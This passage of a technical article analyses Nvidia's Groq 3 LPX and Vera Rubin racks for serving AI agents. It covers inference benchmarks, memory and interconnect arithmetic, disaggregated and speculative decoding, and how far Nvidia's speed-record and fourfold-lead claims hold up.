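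Artificial Analysis ran the tests, but Nvidia supplied the set-up for the GB300 NVL72, its rack from the generation before Rubin. Nvidia reported that each GPU in that rack could serve 57.5 agents, against 1.4 for the older H200. Nvidia gave the speed as 30 tokens per second, although Artificial Analysis does not list that target. The gap may also overstate the newer rack's advantage, because Artificial Analysis had to configure the H200 itself and warned that the H200 might have more room for improvement.

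The benchmark has since replaced its fixed targets with a full curve. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, its throughput figure includes both output tokens and input tokens, even input tokens already in the server's cache. The median answer in these sessions is only about 150 tokens long, so most of the throughput is input, and operators can't treat the figure as the amount of text a system writes.

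SemiAnalysis released AgentX, a benchmark with longer sessions, on 24 August, the day Nvidia announced that LPX was in production. *AgentX Methodology* describes 393 recordings of Claude Code, in which the median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. To protect privacy, the benchmark replaces the text with the same number of synthetic tokens. A draft model can't guess these tokens the way it would guess real code, so SemiAnalysis fixes the number of accepted guesses using results from a separate coding test. Each run lasts an hour, so a faster system gets further through the sessions.

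On this benchmark, Nvidia measured up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt on Vera Rubin NVL72 as on GB300 NVL72, running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 160 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result. The figure is plausible, since one would expect a ratio that large at a speed where the older rack is close to its limit, but it doesn't mean that a Rubin rack does 30 times as much work in general. On Kimi K3, Nvidia put the limit for GB300 at roughly 215 tokens per second per user.

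MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, runs the third benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, and accepts results on a rolling basis. Version 1.0, from November, replays coding sessions and business tasks and checks the model's tool calls. A separate test of coding ability guards against systems that gain speed by making the model worse. Nvidia (2026) compared parts of its two racks on Kimi K3 at an end-to-end speed of at least 50 tokens per second.

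| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Average end-to-end speed per user | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Time to first token (slowest tenth of requests) | Over 4.7 s | Over 2.3 s |
| Throughput | 41,414 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Throughput per kilowatt | 410 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

The Rubin system produced 11 times as much output per kilowatt as the GB300, though MLCommons had not yet verified the Rubin result, only the GB300 one. Nvidia describes the comparison as "at the same response speed" (Koparkar, 2026, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*). That is roughly true of the averages, but the slowest tenth of requests waited about twice as long to begin on Rubin as on the GB300.

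GB300 was also working under poor conditions for a GPU, with just one request per chip. That load may seem too light for a speed of only 56 tokens per second, since the same kind of rack reached 215 on the same model in AgentX. The speeds probably differ partly because the MLPerf figure includes the time to first token. If a 150-token answer starts after two seconds and then arrives at 215 tokens per second, its end-to-end speed is only 56 tokens per second. A chip that sped up decode alone would save at most 0.7 of that answer's 2.7 seconds.

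### How much agent work needs more than GPUs

These results cover the speeds at which most agents run today. GPU racks can serve very large models to many agents at once at the typical 60 tokens per second. Vera Rubin still produced plenty of output at 160 tokens per second.

A speed of 160 tokens per second would already give agents much of the benefit of faster generation. In the 200-turn session from the previous section, it would cut the job from 64 minutes to 47 with ten-second tools, and from 34 to 17 with one-second tools. LPX at 400 tokens per second would save about six more minutes in either case, but the difference would be noticeable only with one-second tools, where the job would take a third less time than on GPUs at 160.

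Many agents don't need even that much. Quilici and colleagues group very long-running agents with batch processing, where operators want as much output as possible and delay hardly matters. LPX would serve these agents worse, because it gains speed by giving up efficiency. It could be justified for a narrower set of tasks, in which an agent works through a long chain of dependent steps with quick tools while someone waits for the result.

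However, the benchmarks could understate the demand for speed. Artificial Analysis based its targets on services that companies already sell, so the targets don't measure how many customers would want 1,000 tokens per second from a very large model if it were available. For gpt-oss-120b, a much smaller open model from OpenAI, Artificial Analysis planned targets of up to 2,000 tokens per second, which suggests there is a market for such speeds when hardware can deliver them.

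None of these published comparisons shows how GPUs perform with a very large model at 400 or 1,000 tokens per second. Nvidia's claim about that range depends on its own curves and on the arithmetic of the decode pass. Both suggest that GPUs are uneconomical at those speeds, and they probably are. But the range where GPUs are economical keeps growing. Across the three models that Nvidia tested in MLPerf Endpoints, Vera Rubin gave each user three to five times the end-to-end speed of GB300 with the same number of requests. An operator replacing older racks would get that increase without buying any LPUs.

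## How Groq 3 LPX generates tokens faster

For every decode pass, a GPU fetches the model's weights from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor. An LPU holds the weights in SRAM, a type of memory on the processor chip itself, and has no HBM. SRAM is much faster than HBM, but each bit takes up far more room, so an LPU can't hold much. The LP30, the LPU in Groq 3 LPX, has 500 megabytes. A Rubin GPU has about 576 times as much memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

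The table compares the two chips and their racks, using Nvidia's specifications. A petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes, and a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

| | One LPU | One Rubin GPU | LPX rack | Vera Rubin NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 500 MB | 288 GB | 128 GB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 150 TB/s | 22 TB/s | About 40 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
| Time to read all of it | 3.3 µs | 13 ms | About 3 µs | 13 ms |
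| Peak arithmetic | 1.2 petaflops (8-bit) | 50 petaflops (4-bit) | 315 petaflops (8-bit) | 3,600 petaflops (4-bit) |

An LPU reads its memory about seven times as fast as a GPU does. An LPX rack reads its memory about 25 times as fast as a GPU rack, because it contains more chips. A GPU could read its entire memory 76 times per second, while an LPU could read its own 300,000 times.

*Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), describes the LP30 as close to the largest single chip that manufacturing equipment can print. SRAM fills much of it and leaves little area for arithmetic. But the chip is easier to supply because it needs no HBM and Samsung manufactures it. Nvidia can therefore build LPUs without using up scarce HBM or its allocation at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its GPUs.

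### Why communication becomes the bottleneck

The model in the August speed test has 31 billion parameters. At one byte per weight, it would fit on 62 LPUs, but spreading it over all 256 gives each LPU less to read. Each then holds 121 megabytes of weights and reads them in 0.8 microseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes roughly another 0.2 microseconds at the rack's peak rate.

At 3,431 tokens per second, the rack has 291 microseconds for each token. Reading the weights takes less than 0.3 per cent of that. Even if the model used two bytes per weight, reading them would take only 1.6 microseconds.

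Communication probably accounts for much of the rest. Tensor parallelism requires the same exchanges of results between LPUs as between GPUs. A model with 60 layers needs 120 exchanges per pass, one after another. For all of them to fit into 291 microseconds, they can take at most 2.4 microseconds each on average. At five microseconds each, the figure used for the GPUs, the exchanges alone would take 600 microseconds, limiting the rack to about 1,700 tokens per second without speculative decoding, however fast its memory was.

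Tom's Hardware gives the delay between two LPUs as 350 nanoseconds. The total delay also depends on how many hops data makes between chips. In March, Nvidia showed a rack with 32 trays of eight LPUs, but Patel and colleagues expected the production version to have 16 trays of 16. They say each LPU links directly to the other 15 in its tray and to one LPU in every other tray, so data can reach any chip in the rack in at most two hops.

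If an exchange takes four hops, two to collect the partial results and two to send out the total, it lasts 1.4 microseconds, and 120 exchanges take 168 microseconds. This rough estimate fits within the time available for a token and is about 200 times the time needed to read the weights.

Patel and colleagues report that Groq never shipped its second-generation LPU because the links could not reach their advertised speed of 112 gigabits per second. Each LP30 chip has 96 links that run at that speed.

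### A schedule fixed before the model runs

On most networks, a chip can't send data immediately. It may have to request the transfer and wait for a confirmation, and the network has to settle conflicts when two chips need the same link. Nvidia calls this delay "first bit latency" and distinguishes it from the time spent moving the data.

Start-up time hardly matters for large transfers, but it does in small-batch decode, where the transfers are tiny. In DeepSeek R1, a large open model, each layer passes 7,168 numbers per token to the next layer, or about seven kilobytes at one byte per number. An LPU using all its links at once could send that in about six nanoseconds. More bandwidth would therefore help very little, so the way to save time is to start each transfer sooner.

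LPX does this by moving the decisions from the hardware to the compiler, the program that turns a model into instructions for the chips. Before the model serves any request, the compiler assigns each weight a place in SRAM. It can then calculate exactly when each operation will finish. The hardware site StorageReview explains in *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX* that data within an LPU moves one step per clock cycle, so after ten cycles it will be ten steps away.

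The compiler plans transfers between chips in the same way. It chooses the link and the clock cycle for each one, and it can route data through other LPUs where there is no direct link. When the model runs, an LPU sends data on the cycle it is ready, and the receiving LPU uses it on the cycle it arrives. The chips don't need a handshake, and no two transfers need the same link at the same time. Messages don't need an address because the schedule determines where they go.

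For this to work, all the chips have to stay synchronized, but each LPU has its own clock, and clocks drift apart. Nvidia says that the links correct for the drift and that software periodically resynchronizes the chips.

Predictable timing also prevents small delays from spreading. When 256 chips share a calculation, they all have to wait for the slowest. Suppose each chip had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being late for an exchange. At least one chip would then be late in 23 per cent of exchanges, so a model with 120 exchanges per token would have about 27 delays on every token.

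LPX also starts sending results before a calculation is complete. An LPU calculates and communicates in units of 320 bytes. If a matrix operation on one chip produces 6,400 one-byte results, they fill 20 units, and the chip can send the first when a twentieth of the work is done. The receiving chip gets its data earlier, and the sending chip keeps calculating during the transfer. In small-batch decode this can save a large part of the transfer time, since no single calculation lasts as long as a whole transfer.

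The schedule also helps manage power. When hundreds of chips begin a heavy calculation together, they suddenly draw more current, and the supply can dip before the power regulators respond. Because the compiler has planned the calculation, LPX can request the current in advance. Nvidia said at Hot Chips that this reduced such dips by 60 per cent and reduced overshoot, ServeTheHome reported. The software also spreads work across each chip to avoid hot spots that would force the chip to slow down. Because the system depends on exact timing, one overheated chip could hold up all the others.

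A fixed schedule suits a dense model best, because every token goes through the same calculations in the same order. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts depends on the token, so the compiler can't know in advance which weights a token will need. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia has to fit this variable work into a static schedule. Nvidia could reserve time on every chip that a token might use, but some of that time would go unused.

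### How many racks a large model needs

LPX trades memory capacity for speed. At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, a model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2,000 gigabytes. Each LPX rack holds 128 gigabytes, so an operator would need 16 racks, with 4,096 LPUs in total, just to hold the weights. At 4 bits per weight, the model would need eight racks. A single NVL72 rack has room for ten copies of the 8-bit model.

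The 8-bit figure is safer for the current chip. According to ServeTheHome's *Decoding the Future of Inference At NVIDIA*, the LP30 supports number formats only down to 8 bits, and Nvidia plans to add its own 4-bit format with the LP35 in 2027. Eight racks would be enough today only if the LPUs could store weights at 4 bits and expand them before each calculation.

KV caches also take up memory. Suppose the 2-trillion-parameter model serves 100 users with long contexts, and each user's cache takes up 10 gigabytes. The caches add 1,000 gigabytes, which raises the total at 8 bits to 24 racks. Ian Buck, a vice-president at Nvidia, gave reporters a similar estimate in March. He said that LPUs could run a whole large model on their own, but that it would take dozens of racks and "the economics of doing that with that many chips just don't work" (transcript in Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026*, 2026).

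More racks don't necessarily make the model faster for one user, either. Links between LPX racks carry much less data than links inside them, so a natural way to split a very large model is by layer. Each rack holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next rack. Only one rack works on a given token at a time, so an operator with 16 racks needs at least 16 groups of users' tokens in progress at once to keep every rack busy.

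Memory capacity can limit the number of users even for the mid-sized model in the speed test. The model's weights leave 97 gigabytes of SRAM free on one LPX rack, enough for 48 users if each has a 2-gigabyte cache. An NVL72 rack with a copy of the model on every GPU could hold caches of that size for about 9,200 users.

LPX also has a larger store of memory. Nvidia lists 12 terabytes of DDR5, the ordinary memory used in servers, for each rack. But LPUs can't read it fast enough to use it like SRAM. Patel and colleagues describe one 100-gigabit link from each LPU to the chips that control most of this memory. All 256 links together could carry 3.2 terabytes per second, less than a ten-thousandth of the SRAM bandwidth. Reading a 2-gigabyte cache through them would take 0.6 milliseconds, about twice as long as generating a whole token at the record speed. DDR5 is therefore better suited to storing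 the caches of agents that are waiting for their tools.

### LPX for the whole of decode

Nvidia addresses the capacity problem by splitting the work between LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72. Engineers call this disaggregated inference, which means running different stages or parts of a model on different hardware. Operators already do it with GPUs alone, using some for prefill and others for decode. It is worthwhile if the better-suited hardware saves more time or money than moving data between the machines takes. In its August technical post, Nvidia describes three ways to divide the work between the two racks.

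In the simplest setup, the GPUs handle prefill and LPX handles all of decode. The GPUs send the KV cache to LPX once per turn. LPX already has the weights in SRAM, so it can then generate the entire answer without the GPUs.

The transfer matters more when the answer is short. If it takes 20 milliseconds, it adds little more than 1 per cent to the time for a 5,000-token answer, which takes about 1.5 seconds at the record speed. The median turn in the *TraceLab* logs of coding agents had only 214 tokens, which LPX could generate in 62 milliseconds, so the same transfer would make that turn's decode about a third longer.

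This arrangement gives LPX its highest speeds because no data crosses between the racks while the model generates tokens. It also needs the most SRAM, since LPX holds both the weights and the caches. A single rack can therefore hold only models well below 128 billion parameters at 8 bits. Larger models need several racks, and the cost soon becomes hard to justify.

### Splitting every layer between GPUs and LPUs

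For very large models, Nvidia mainly promotes a finer division. Each layer of a language model has two main parts. The attention part uses the KV cache to relate the current token to earlier ones. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, using only fixed weights. The experts in a mixture-of-experts model are feed-forward blocks.

Attention needs a lot of memory and gains little from larger batches, because each user has a separate cache that grows with the context. The feed-forward weights stay the same size however long the context is, and all users share them. Patel and colleagues argue that attention therefore suits GPUs, which have more memory and handle variable work well, while the feed-forward part suits the LPUs' fixed schedule.

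To generate a token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer and send the result, a list of several thousand numbers, to the LPX rack. The LPUs there run it through the chosen experts and return the output to the GPUs, which start on the next layer. The process repeats through the rest of the model, then starts again for the next token.

This exchange happens at every layer that uses full attention, which covers the whole context. Many recent models use full attention in only some of their layers and a form that needs less computation in the others, so they need fewer exchanges.

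The exchanges involve little data, about 0.9 megabytes per token for DeepSeek R1, which has 61 layers, at one byte per number. The delay is a bigger problem. Buck said the two kinds of rack could together reach 1,000 tokens per second, which allows one millisecond per token. If a model has 60 full-attention layers, each layer gets 16.7 microseconds for attention, the feed-forward calculation and the trip in both directions.

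If each crossing takes five microseconds, the crossings use 10 of the 16.7 microseconds, leaving less than seven for calculations. At 400 tokens per second, each layer gets 41.7 microseconds, so the crossings fit much more easily. At the record speed of 3,431, each layer would get only 4.9 microseconds, less than a single crossing takes. Speculative decoding loosens these limits, since a pass that produces three tokens can last three times as long. Even so, the record on a mid-sized model is weak evidence of how fast LPX can run a very large one with these crossings.

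Nvidia reduces the waste by dividing users into small groups, or micro-batches. While the LPUs work on one group's tokens, the GPUs compute attention for another group. This keeps both racks busy and lowers the running cost per token, but it doesn't generate any one user's tokens faster. If attention, the feed-forward calculation and the two transfers between racks take five microseconds each, a token needs 20 microseconds per layer however many groups there are.

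The split also leaves attention limited by HBM bandwidth. Buck acknowledged that a context of 400,000 tokens "significantly changes the token rate". LPX can remove the time that GPUs spend reading feed-forward weights, but the GPUs still have to read a large cache at every step of a long agent session.

### Buck's two racks

Buck said this division made LPX economical because Nvidia could match the performance of dozens of LPX racks with two of them and one Vera Rubin rack. The arithmetic does not support that rack count for the largest models, at least if the LPUs hold all the feed-forward weights.

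StorageReview calculated that feed-forward layers hold between 95 and 99 per cent of the parameters in several large open models. Moving attention to the GPUs therefore frees hardly any of the SRAM needed for weights, though it does free the SRAM that KV caches would have needed. The table converts StorageReview's parameter counts into whole LPX racks.

| Model | Feed-forward parameters | Racks at 8 bits | Racks at 4 bits |
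|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 115 billion | 1 | 1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 225 billion | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 669 billion | 6 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.02 trillion | 8 | 4 |

StorageReview estimates that DeepSeek R1 needs about five racks, but 669 gigabytes is slightly more than five racks can hold. A 2-trillion-parameter model with a similar structure would still need 16 racks at 8 bits and eight at 4 bits. Two racks hold 256 gigabytes, about an eighth of that model's weights at 8 bits.

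Buck's figure makes more sense as a ratio, since in the same answer he spoke of combining the racks one-to-one, one-to-two or one-to-four across a large data centre. With two LPX racks for every Vera Rubin rack, an operator could serve the 2-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits using 16 LPX racks and eight Vera Rubin racks. That is a big installation to buy before having any customers, though it could serve many users once it was running. Alternatively, the GPUs could run some of the experts, since Buck said either chip can do either job, but the LPUs would then speed up only part of the feed-forward work.

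### LPX as a source of draft tokens

LPX can also speed up a very large model without holding any of its weights. In this arrangement, the LPUs run the draft model for speculative decoding, and the GPUs in the other rack run the large model. Each rack keeps its own KV cache. The LPUs send each group of draft tokens to the GPUs, which send back information about which tokens the large model rejected.

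This needs much less LPX capacity. Patel and colleagues say that draft models take up tens of gigabytes, so one rack could hold a draft model's weights whatever the size of the target model. The delay between racks also matters less, because the racks exchange data once per group instead of at every full-attention layer.

The gain in speed is also smaller, because the large model still runs at GPU speed. If d is the time to draft a group of tokens, r the delay between the racks, v the time to check the group and a the average number of tokens each round produces, then

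speed = a / (d + r + v)

Suppose the GPUs take 5 milliseconds to check a group and each round produces three tokens. If drafting on the GPUs takes 1.5 milliseconds, a user gets about 460 tokens per second. If LPX cuts the drafting time to 0.3 milliseconds but adds a 0.1-millisecond delay, the user gets about 560. With instant drafting and no delay, the limit would be 600.

LPX can do better than that if the operator uses the time it saves to improve the drafts. A larger draft model might guess more tokens correctly, and if each round then produced five tokens in the same 5.4 milliseconds, the user would get about 930 tokens per second. The gain depends on the text, since code with a lot of routine syntax is easier to guess than unusual reasoning. Patel and colleagues say speculative decoding usually adds 1.5 to 2 tokens per pass, so five tokens per round would be unusually good.

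Nvidia also suggests letting the draft model keep drafting while the GPUs check its earlier tokens. That would hide some of the drafting time and the delay between racks. But whenever the large model rejects a token, LPX has to discard everything it drafted after that point.

### Connecting a fixed schedule to variable GPUs

All three arrangements have to connect LPUs, which follow a schedule fixed to the clock cycle, with GPUs, whose timing varies. A GPU may finish an attention calculation slightly earlier or later depending on the length of the context and its other work. If an LPU were scheduled to use data from a GPU on a particular cycle and the data arrived late, the schedule would fail.

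Nvidia links the LPUs to the GPUs through field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. ServeTheHome describes them as a bridge between the LPUs' synchronized timing and the GPUs' variable timing. They presumably hold incoming data until the LPUs' schedule has a place for it. Patel and colleagues add that the FPGAs translate between the LPUs' own links and Ethernet, the standard network that connects LPX to the GPUs. The FPGAs also control most of the rack's DDR5 memory.

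Nvidia says on its product page that the connection reduces latency "to near zero", but gives no number. Each trip between an LPU and a GPU passes through an FPGA and an Ethernet network, and the data may then have to wait for its place in the schedule. This delay matters little if the transfer happens once per turn, but if it happens 60 times per token, a few microseconds each way can determine the speed of the whole system.

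The connection is awkward partly because Nvidia brought LPX to market so quickly. Buck said the LP30 was largely Groq's existing design and that Nvidia could make only limited changes to it. NVLink, the fast connection Nvidia uses between its GPUs, will come to LPUs with the LP40 in 2028. ServeTheHome noted that Nvidia had not yet made clear whether NVLink would connect LPUs directly to GPUs or only to each other.

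Nvidia uses Dynamo, its program for distributing inference work across a data centre, to manage the GPUs and LPUs together. Dynamo sends prefill to the GPUs, directs each request to the machines that already have its cache, and keeps requests that need a fast answer out of long queues. It also coordinates the exchange between the GPUs, which handle attention, and the LPUs, which handle feed-forward work.

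### Why total efficiency falls

Nvidia's Hot Chips curves showed total efficiency dropping as LPUs did more of the work, even though SRAM uses less energy than HBM. Groq (2024), promoting an earlier LPU, said that fetching one bit takes about 6 picojoules from HBM and 0.3 from on-chip SRAM.

Batching explains much of the difference. By Groq's figures, reading 31 gigabytes of weights takes about 1.5 joules from HBM and 0.07 joules from SRAM, so LPUs use about a twentieth of the energy for this step when each system serves one user. But a GPU can read the weights once for all the users in its batch. With 20 users, the GPU uses about as much energy per user for this step as LPUs serving one user, and with 128 users it uses about a sixth as much.

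LPUs can also serve users in batches, but they run out of memory sooner. If they had space for more KV caches, which users can't share, they would still save energy when reading them. As it is, an operator has to power hundreds or thousands of LPUs to hold one copy of a large model, and at high speeds only a few users share that power. Running attention on the GPUs makes room for more users, but both racks then draw power, and each spends some time waiting for the other unless there are enough users to keep both busy.

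The fall in efficiency is relative to GPUs serving large batches slowly. At speeds that GPUs can barely reach, adding LPUs can increase the output per megawatt. Operators should therefore send LPX only the requests that need the extra speed. Buck made a similar distinction in March, when he listed reasoning chatbots, offline inference and deep research among the jobs that Vera Rubin NVL72 can serve by itself. Agents usually do deep research, so some agent work may not need LPX.

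## What the speed record measured

Nvidia's main evidence that LPX can generate tokens fast enough, and faster than rival machines, is a test on one model. Artificial Analysis sent requests to an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B, an open model that Google released in April 2026. With 100,000 tokens of input, the answers arrived at a median of 3,431 tokens per second, according to Nvidia. With 10,000 tokens of input, the median was 3,382. (A chart in StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* shows 3,401, and the press release rounds the record to 3,400.)

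For agents, the most useful result may be that the two speeds are so close, even though the KV cache is about ten times as large in the longer test. On a GPU, the larger cache would slow each pass noticeably. If the cache takes up 2 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens, one Rubin GPU needs 91 microseconds to read it, nearly a third of the 291 microseconds LPX takes to generate a whole token. The SRAM in a full LPX rack could deliver the same data in 0.05 microseconds.

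Coding agents work with contexts this long. The median request in the AgentX recordings had about 142,000 input tokens. Nvidia expects LPX to maintain its speed with several hundred thousand tokens of context, but tests with Gemma can check that claim only up to a point. Gemma's context window, the most text it can take into account, is limited to 256,000 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B*.

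### How Artificial Analysis ran the test

Tom's Hardware reported that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another and took the median speed, so the LPX system never had to serve two users at once. The requests went to a private endpoint, an address not open to the public. StorageReview dates the measurement to 21 August, three days before the announcement. Nvidia says the machines were in its own data centres, while Tom's Hardware says the endpoint ran through Google Cloud. Both could be right if Google Cloud passed the requests on to Nvidia's machines.

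Artificial Analysis counts tokens with the same tokenizer, o200k_base, for every model and provider. A tokenizer is the program that divides text into tokens, and different models come with different ones. If Gemma wrote a passage as 1,100 of its own tokens and o200k_base divided it into 1,000, the passage would count as 1,000. Using one tokenizer makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't affect a comparison between two machines running the same model.

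A provider can also gain speed by storing a model's weights less precisely, which may make the answers worse. One service in *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of companies that offer the model, uses a 4-bit version. Nvidia says its own tests and Artificial Analysis' tests found no loss of precision or quality in LPX's outputs. Nvidia published no scores with that statement, but there is no particular reason to doubt it, since an outside firm took part in the check.

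The record almost certainly leaves out the wait for the first token, because otherwise a tenfold longer input would have lowered the speed. Nvidia doesn't report that wait or say whether LPUs or GPUs handled prefill. Artificial Analysis has since adopted a stricter measure. Its *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, an edition of the comparison with data from late October, defines output speed as end-to-end speed, which includes the wait for the first token, and averages it over single requests and agent sessions of many turns.

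LPX would score lower on a measure that includes the wait for the first token. At the record speed, it generates a 5,000-token answer in about 1.5 seconds. If the first token arrives after two seconds, the whole request takes about 3.5 seconds and the speed falls to about 1,450 tokens per second.

### Why the speed was higher on code

Nvidia also ran SPEED-Bench, an open-source benchmark, on the same model. On the benchmark's coding questions, LPX reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second, 39 per cent above the Artificial Analysis record. A fifth of the tasks ran at more than 5,500. Nvidia made this measurement itself and doesn't state the length of the inputs.

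Gemma 4 31B is a dense model, so it does the same calculations for every token, and LPX runs them on a schedule fixed in advance. If each pass produced exactly one token, the system should write Python about as fast as a history essay.

Speculative decoding would explain the difference, since a draft model guesses routine code more easily than most prose. If accepted guesses let the main model produce 2.5 tokens per pass in the Artificial Analysis test, then at the same number of passes per second it would need about 3.5 tokens per pass to reach the SPEED-Bench median and four to match the fastest fifth. These are ordinary numbers for speculative decoding. Nvidia lists the technique among the ways to pair LPX with GPUs but doesn't say that either test used it, so this explanation is an inference.

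Other explanations are possible. Nvidia may have counted tokens in SPEED-Bench with Gemma's own tokenizer, whose count could differ from the o200k_base count by several per cent or more. It may also have measured speed at the machine, without network delays. Shorter inputs are a less likely cause, because LPX was no faster with 10,000-token inputs than with 100,000-token inputs. But neither the tokenizer nor the network easily explains why speeds varied so much within SPEED-Bench, where the fastest fifth of tasks ran at least 16 per cent above the median.

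If the inference is right, LPX's speed on a given model varies with the task. A coding agent would get tokens faster than the record suggests when writing a familiar kind of function, and might get them more slowly when reasoning about an unusual bug.

### Is LPX four times as fast as its nearest rival?

In its press release, Nvidia claimed "4x faster responsiveness" than "the nearest alternative platform" without naming the platform. ServeTheHome guessed that it was the Cerebras CS-3. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026), which relays a report by The Register, also identifies Cerebras as the runner-up, at 882 tokens per second with the same 100,000 tokens of input. Tom's Hardware puts the next-fastest public endpoint at 870. Either number makes LPX 3.9 times as fast, which rounds to Nvidia's 4x.

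However, the two machines ran under different conditions. LPX handled only the test's requests, one at a time. StorageReview and Tom's Hardware both point out that the rival endpoints were production services shared by many customers. Sharing a machine usually slows it for each user. In the earlier simplified example of a single GPU, going from one user to eight slowed each of them by 30 per cent. The Cerebras service's load during the test is unknown.

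In June, Cerebras (2026) announced a much higher speed on this model: 1,851 tokens per second, also measured by Artificial Analysis. Cerebras did not state the context length, so the result may come from a much shorter input. The table lists the published speeds for Gemma 4 31B.

| System | Source of the measurement | Input tokens | Conditions | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPX | Artificial Analysis, August | 100,000 | Private, one request at a time | 3,431 |
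| LPX | Artificial Analysis, August | 10,000 | Same private system | 3,382 |
| LPX | Nvidia, SPEED-Bench coding | Not stated | Nvidia's own run | 4,767 |
| LPX | Nvidia, Hot Chips talk | Not stated | Number of users not stated | 10,996 |
| Cerebras | Artificial Analysis, August | 100,000 | Shared public service | 882 |
| Cerebras | Artificial Analysis, June | Not stated | Not stated | 1,851 |

Cerebras took 0.54 milliseconds per token at 1,851 tokens per second and 1.13 milliseconds at 882. A larger KV cache or more users on the machine could account for the extra 0.6 milliseconds, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

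The published speeds do give a rough range for a fair comparison at 100,000 tokens. A private Cerebras system would presumably run at least as fast as the shared one, so LPX would be at most 3.9 times as fast. If 1,851 tokens per second is about the best Cerebras could do on this model in August, LPX would be at least 1.9 times as fast. Neither published Cerebras speed comes close to LPX's 3,431, so Nvidia's claim to the record holds, but the factor of four is the upper end of the range.

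Artificial Analysis measured output speed, which is only one part of "responsiveness." The median turn in the *TraceLab* logs had 214 output tokens, which take 0.06 seconds at LPX's record speed and 0.24 seconds at Cerebras's 882 tokens per second. If both systems also need 0.15 seconds for prefill, the turn takes 0.21 seconds on LPX and 0.39 on Cerebras, so LPX is 1.9 times as fast. Time spent on tools further reduces LPX's relative advantage. The 200-turn session with one-second tool calls takes 7 minutes on LPX and would take less than 9 at the Cerebras speed.

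The nearest alternative can also change from month to month, depending on who sells the model. Cerebras offered Gemma 4 31B as a preview "for a limited time", and it is not among the ten providers in the October comparison. In the other edition, which uses 10,000 input tokens by default, the fastest provider is SambaNova, another AI chip maker, at 488 tokens per second. Nvidia could claim a sevenfold lead over that service without improving LPX.

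### How many chips set the record?

Nvidia says only that the test used an LPX system, not how many of the rack's 256 LPUs ran the model. That number affects the cost of the record. If the model needed only 64 LPUs, a rack could hold four copies and give four users that speed at once. If it needed all 256, the entire rack may have served one user.

At 8 bits per weight, Gemma takes up 30.7 gigabytes, so it needs at least 62 LPUs to fit in memory. Each tray in the rack holds 16 LPUs, so the minimum is four trays, with 64 LPUs and 32 gigabytes of SRAM.

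The model would barely fit on 64 LPUs. At 8 bits, the weights leave 1.3 gigabytes for everything else, including the KV cache. With 100,000 tokens of context, the cache could take up only 13 kilobytes per token, and any draft model would have to share that space. If Nvidia's "no loss of precision" means that it kept the weights at 16 bits instead, they take up 61 gigabytes and need at least 123 LPUs. So 64 LPUs seem too few for the long-context test, unless Gemma's cache is unusually compact or Nvidia kept part of it elsewhere.

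The speed doesn't help settle the number of chips. Pixel Magazine suggests that Nvidia split the model into a pipeline, with each LPU holding a few layers and passing its results to the next. A token would then go through 62 chips in series. They would need 205 microseconds in total to read the weights and about 21 to pass on the results. Even if the arithmetic took another 51 microseconds, the system could generate about 3,600 tokens per second, slightly more than the record. These figures assume peak rates, so a real pipeline would be slower, but speculative decoding could make up the difference.

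Nvidia instead credits "high tensor parallelism". Each LPU would need about 3.2 microseconds to read its part of the weights if there were 64 LPUs, and 0.8 microseconds if there were 256, a full rack. The 2.4 microseconds saved is less than 1 per cent of the time LPX had for each token. If communication took the same time in both cases, a full rack would be hardly any faster than a quarter of one, and the other 192 LPUs would be useful mainly for their memory.

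At Hot Chips, Nvidia showed a much higher number for the same model, 10,996 tokens per second. Igor Arsovski, who was Groq's chief architect before he joined Nvidia, presented the figure and called it "self-reported". ServeTheHome rounded it to 11,000 and described it as the decode speed of a single rack.

This figure adds little to the record because it's unclear whether it was the speed for one user or the total for several. A total would mean about three users at the record speed, or two at the 5,500 tokens per second of the fastest SPEED-Bench tasks, and the model would then need only part of a rack. A single user could also reach this speed. The earlier rough estimate of communication time, 168 microseconds per pass, allows almost 6,000 passes per second, so speculative decoding would have to produce about two tokens per pass.

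Even an exact chip count would not show whether LPX is cheaper or more efficient than Cerebras. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, the disc that other companies cut into dozens of chips. A wafer has room for roughly 60 chips the size of the LP30, so 64 LPUs use about as much silicon area as one Cerebras processor.

An operator needs to know how many users a machine can serve at a given speed, and how much the machine costs to buy and power. Artificial Analysis tested LPX with one user, so the total output was 3,431 tokens per second. By the idealized formula in the earlier section, a single Rubin GPU serving eight users would produce about 3,700 tokens per second on a model of this size, though each user would get only 470. An LPX rack may well serve more users with little loss of speed, since it spends so little time reading weights, but Nvidia has not shown how quickly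 the speed falls as more users join.

### Larger models, more users and GPUs

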